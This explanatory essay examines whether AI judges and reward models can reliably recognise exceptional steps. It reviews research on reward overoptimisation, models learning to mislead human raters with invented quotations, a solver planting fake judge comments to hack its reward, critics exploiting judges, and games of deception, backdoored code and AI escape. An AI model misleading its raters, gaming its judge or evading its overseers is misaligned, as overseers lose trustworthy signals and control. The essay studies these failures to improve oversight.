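Having more candidates to choose from leads to better steps, but only up to about 100 candidates. Beyond that, the learner increasingly picks steps that fool the judge, even as the measured score keeps rising. With 10,000 candidates, using the judge is no better than choosing at random. A learner that needs 10,000 attempts to find an exceptional step will also find about ten steps that fool this judge.

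In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones on its labels. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Making the small reward model larger or training it on more data delayed the fall. In another, more recent case, models trained on mathematics exploited process reward models.

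Even moderate errors make the best steps hard to rank. A judge whose typical error is half as large as the typical difference between steps ranks two random steps correctly about 85% of the time. For two steps from the best 1%, this falls to about 65%, because the best steps differ much less from one another. A judge can therefore be accurate on average but not much better than chance on the steps where a strong learner most needs guidance.

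*Chasing the Tail* (2025), by Junkai Zhang and colleagues, argues that over-optimisation depends mostly on whether a judge can tell excellent answers from merely great ones, and that mistakes about poor answers do much less harm. Examples of excellent answers are scarce when the model is still mediocre, so the researchers used strong answers from other models to write more discriminating grading criteria. This reduced over-optimisation in their experiments. No such examples exist yet for steps better than any existing model or person would take.

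Retraining the judge during the run can also help, but Yang and colleagues warn that a learner and its judge may adapt to each other while performance, measured independently, stagnates or declines. Someone has to keep checking both against evidence that neither has influenced.

### How much do exceptional steps matter?

In games, a system can probably do without most exceptional moves. In the earlier example, small gains on 40 moves added 20 percentage points to the win rate. Suppose an exceptional move adds 10 points but is available in only one game in five. Missing all of these moves lowers the win rate by 2 points, a tenth of what the small gains add. Even the best move has limited value, because it can't raise the chance of winning above 100% and its benefit doesn't carry over to the next game.

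Small gains are also valuable in engineering because they often multiply. Seventy improvements of 1% each double an engine's performance. Engineers can usually test a part before they rely on it, so a wrong approval wastes a prototype, not the whole project. Small gains run out when a design approaches its physical limits. Improving propellers, for example, would never have given airliners the speed that jet engines did. But switches to a new design are rare, and most progress after them comes from ordinary steps.

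Research probably depends on exceptional steps more than games or engineering do, because the value of a discovery has no cap and others can build on it indefinitely. Suppose a funder supports 3,000 projects. One is worth 10,000 units and the rest are worth 1 each. If a judge makes every ordinary project 50% better but rejects the exceptional one, the funder gains about 1,500 units and loses 10,000. If the best project were worth only 500 units, the small improvements would outweigh the loss.

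Good measurements of how unequal the values are would settle much of this question, but they are hard to find. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate by Greg Stevens and James Burley that companies go through more than 3,000 ideas for each commercial success. This suggests successes are about as rare as the base-rate calculation assumed, to within a factor of about three. But the count includes raw ideas that someone could dismiss in a minute, and an ordinary profitable product counts as a success.

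An exceptional result also doesn't always require an exceptional step. Abdulsalam's model found its shortcuts by combining rules it already knew, and many discoveries may consist of a long series of sensible steps that nobody had the patience to complete. If a system works faster than people do, it could make these discoveries even with a judge who approves only steps that look sensible. With such a judge, though, it would miss discoveries that begin with a step most experts consider a mistake.

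Human researchers make some of those discoveries because they don't have to convince everyone. If 20 funders each have an independent 10% chance of backing a strange proposal, at least one backs it 88% of the time. A panel of the same 20 people that averages its scores would almost certainly turn it down. The separate funders also support far more bad proposals than the panel would. If each has a 1% chance of backing a given bad proposal, it gets funded 18% of the time. A research community can tolerate this because experiments eventually expose most of the failures. Training on a single judge's scores, or on the average of many, leaves no way for one supporter among many to get an unusual step rewarded.

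## Can the judge be made stronger than an unaided human?

The funders in that example misjudge proposals by accident. A learner earns a reward whenever its judge approves a step, so it can also gain by making bad steps look good. Developers can strengthen the judge against both problems, mostly with help from other AI systems. A critic can point out flaws, a scorer can learn from easy cases and move on to hard ones, several judges can vote, or the judge can consider what is likely to follow a step before scoring it.

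### Answers that convince the raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens to human raters when a model trains on ratings like theirs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train chatbots on people's preferences. One model answered questions about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. Both were rewarded by an automatic stand-in for human raters. A reward model trained on human judgments scored the answers, while programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

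Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to check each answer against the text. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
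| Questions, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of answers that were correct. In the first row, the raters became less accurate than chance. The question-answering models had learned to invent more convincing statistics and quotations, and the programming model wrote tangled programs that passed every test the raters thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often.

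In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious faults. The reward model for the questions never saw the text they were about, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model in training saw only 482 tokens of the text, out of about 5,000 on average. This left 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable, so the model couldn't learn to be right.

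They repeated one of the two question experiments with the full text and a newer language model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the texts again, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain the hacking. They did not repeat the human study. They inspected the programming task without rerunning it, and found that the training setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

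The original figures therefore probably exaggerate the effect for a judge who can see the evidence. They may apply better to research proposals, where the judge also has to score an argument without the facts that would settle it.

### Critics and debate

A critic reads a proposed step and tells the judge what is wrong with it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposing sides before the judge. Both methods assume that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. Another advantage of both is that the critic can be as capable as the learner, or even the same model.

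Early results were mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges. When the judge could see all the evidence, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's accuracy score was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when the judge heard only the solver's defence. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

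The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism for itself. One judge that didn't benefit had done its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one, because it mostly summarised the criticism. Every strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including in the two pairings where criticism didn't help, so this evaluation–generation gap did not predict where criticism would help. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost nothing.

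These judges scored answers from models that were not learning from the scores. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training. A model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker, frozen model with no answer key voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model in training also played the critic, which received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

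Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. This judge was given the full problem and solution, so the faults in Wen and colleagues' experiment can't explain this hacking.

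| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy declines after its peak is hard to use.

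The main failure was that the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every case by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 50 to 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. Asking the solver for short, numbered steps did not help. In runs without a critic, accuracy peaked lower with these steps and then declined faster, although the judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution rather than one on each step.

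A critic is rewarded for getting steps rejected, which is a problem when the steps are exceptional. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was right. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, too, criticism mostly helped judges to reject wrong answers. The judge described earlier approved 50 exceptional steps along with 9,999 bad ones. If a critic led that judge to reject 90% of the bad steps and none of the exceptional ones, the exceptional share of approvals would rise from 0.5% to about 5%. But if its objections also led the judge to reject most of the exceptional steps, the learner would lose the steps it most needed.

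Debate may help human judges more than AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer left it near 50%. The gain from debate is real, but the resulting accuracy is only 7.6 points above what guessing would give. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be chance.

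### From easy problems to hard ones

People can reliably judge easy work, and a scorer trained on those judgments might also judge harder work correctly. This is plausible when hard solutions consist of familiar kinds of steps. For example, "24 − 3 = 21" is as easy to check on page 40 of a calculation as in a school exercise.

Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), using competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained a process reward model on levels 1 to 3, then used its step scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model on problems of every level. Their method used no answers to the hard problems. The table gives the share of problems solved in their best set of runs.

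| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then final-answer rewards on easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Then final-answer rewards on all problems | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
| Then step scores on all problems, plus answers to easy ones | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Training with the step scores produced a better model than training with the true answers to all the problems. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. On hard ones, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of roughly 260. The step labels in these runs came from sampled completions. In another set of runs, with human step labels, accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven problems.

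The scorers were more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Weighting each solution's vote by its score beat an ordinary majority vote, and the gain was larger on hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter scorer also helped a 34-billion-parameter model choose, so a judge can help a model larger than itself.

Transfer from easy problems to hard ones is limited because some hard problems need ideas that never appear in easy ones. A judge trained on beginners' games of Go would evaluate captures well but influence in the centre poorly, so it would be no help with Move 37. Transfer probably works best for checking that steps are valid and worst for recognising exceptional steps, because easy problems contain few steps like them.

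### Pooling many judges

Combining judges reduces the errors they don't share. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions Weaver, a system that merges the signals of several unreliable judges to select among a model's attempts. The weight each judge gets matters a good deal. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A simple majority is right only 74% of the time, because the two weaker judges can outvote the best one. Giving the best judge enough weight to outvote the other two raises this to 80%. If the weaker judges were right 70% of the time instead, a simple majority would be right 83% of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

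Setting the weights requires knowing how reliable each judge is. Without an answer key, a developer can estimate this from how often the judges agree, on the theory that independent judges agree mainly when they are right. But judges with the same blind spot also agree when they are wrong, so this method gives them too much weight. AI judges often share blind spots, as shown by the nine-judge panel that had only about two independent votes.

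Carro and colleagues found the same contrast between people and models in panels as in single judges. With groups of three to seven judges, weighted voting after a debate raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any group method they tried. None of the methods significantly improved panels of AI judges, even with more members. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, outnumbered members gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In diverse panels, they gave up wrong answers more often. A judge who recognises an exceptional step will usually be outnumbered, so panels judging such steps need diverse members and perhaps should vote without discussion.

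### Letting the judge look ahead

In lookahead, a model shows the judge several likely continuations before the judge scores a step. For the earlier move C, showing the judge the winning follow-up would be enough. Playing games to the end greatly improved the scores in backgammon, but a backgammon program can follow exact rules.

For research, a model has to predict the results of experiments instead of computing them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, measured how accurate such predictions are. Models read the description of an experiment and the earlier experiments in the same project, with their scores, then predicted the new score. The test used 1,173 experiments on four AI research tasks and measured each error relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next.

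Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. The most recent models' average error was roughly halfway between the two. Forecasts this accurate can keep a judge from approving an obvious failure, but they can't reliably rank two good experiments. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

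Prediction errors build up over several steps, just as mistakes do in a long solution. A model is also likely to predict the usual continuation, but an exceptional step may be good only because of an unusual one. If the learner supplies the continuations itself, they will best reflect what it would do next, but it could gain reward by showing only the favourable ones. A critic that supplies the bad continuations could correct for this, but it could also bias the judgement in the other direction.

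### When the learner outgrows the judge

All these methods get harder to use as the learner becomes more capable than its judge. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The solver hacked the weakened judge faster, and the critic won cases by inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy that the normal judge had achieved with a critic.

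Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success depends on the size of the gap. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it, and gave each model a chess-style rating for each role. They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The table gives their estimates for these chains when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. In a fair contest, a 400-point lead means winning 91% of the time.

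| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Adding steps to the chain of oversight doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer and a system with equal general ability are equally good at a game. Covering a gap of 400 points in one step then succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together. If the game instead gives the overseer a head start of 400 points in each step, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, and four steps 52%. Splitting the gap helps only if the overseer has an advantage at each step, and even then only up to a point.

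Engels and colleagues therefore recommend games that favour the overseer and in which overseers gain more from extra ability than deceivers do. Debate came closest, since more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, the attackers improved faster, though mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked, not because they hid it better.

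These percentages are not forecasts for real training. The models date from early 2025 or before and were prompted to play a role. The games also test whether an overseer can catch deception, and a judge could be excellent at that and still fail to recognise a brilliant experiment.

### A model that chose experiments better than experts

If people can't judge well enough even with help, a model might do the judging. The main result of *TasteVal* suggests that models can already choose some research steps better than experts can. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. They recruited 24 experts, paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, and had at least two attempt each problem. The experts and models only described experiments and drew conclusions. A separate AI coder ran the experiments for all of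 them, on a single chip for up to 40 hours.

A model is twice as efficient as an expert if it reaches the same score in half the computing time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which corresponds to about 17 hours of experiments instead of 40. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

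The model saw a score after each experiment and could change course, unlike a judge who must approve a proposal before it is tried. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring rule from an earlier model, Opus 5.0. Its efficiency relative to experts who had seen both fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be chance. The best experts also measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, which models rarely did.

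None of this required exceptional steps. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the published literature, and it found no entirely new component. The experts' submissions contained none either. The result is evidence that a model can beat experts at the steady, sensible improvements that make up most engineering progress.

Two other tests give a less favourable picture of AI judgment made before any results are in. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, ranked them and forecast their success. Another system then tried to run them all, and three models assessed the results. The proposers' top choices matched the most valued experiment more often than random picks did, but not clearly more often than the first experiment each proposer wrote down.

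*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that human communities actually pursued. The models found the general directions more easily than the specific approaches, and they fell well short of the human level even when they made up to 17 times as many proposals. But this standard measures agreement with what people did, so a model would also be marked down for a good idea that everyone had missed.

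### What people give up for a stronger judge

If a Go program had trained in 2016 on the scores of KataGo, a program that later rated Move 37 as a good move, it could have learned the move without any person understanding it. A stronger judge accepts more such steps for reasons that people don't see and therefore can no longer check. In terms of MONA's range of approval methods, the developer goes from relying on the judge's own foresight to trusting a better predictor.

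One way to limit the loss is to have the judge return evidence with its verdict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a system that breaks an AI agent's work into claims, works out what must be true for the task to be complete, runs checks on the finished product, and keeps a record that a person or program can replay. The test used 36 computing tasks on which an agent had succeeded in some of its five attempts and failed in others. The system ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 tasks, compared with 24 when the same language model scored only the transcripts. The system also exposed some attempts in which an agent had cheated the benchmark's official tests.

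Evidence of this kind exists for finished work, but there is little of it for proposals. When the system can't establish a claim, it marks the claim as unverified and ranks that attempt below one with partial support. That rule would put a strange but brilliant research proposal near the bottom, because its supporting evidence doesn't exist yet.

The way a superhuman judge was trained may make it untrustworthy. If it learned from human approval of its verdicts, it may have learned to give verdicts that people like. A judge that learned from real results avoids this problem, but the learner is then in effect training on predicted outcomes, with many of the risks of outcome training. Kenton and colleagues expect that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. Such a judge would be better than a person at detecting the learner's tricks, but it would probably share many of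 the learner's blind spots.

A track record can establish trust where results arrive quickly. Go players trust KataGo because it wins. The standard is much higher for finding rare exceptional steps. In the earlier example, the judge could wrongly approve no more than one bad step in 20,000. To be 95% confident that a judge meets that standard, a developer would have to see it reject about 60,000 bad steps without a mistake. Computers can produce that many lines of mathematics or short experiments with known results, but hardly that many year-long research projects. For long projects, the developer would have to assume that a judge with a good record on short ones stays reliable, and that it doesn't behave differently once nobody can check its verdicts.
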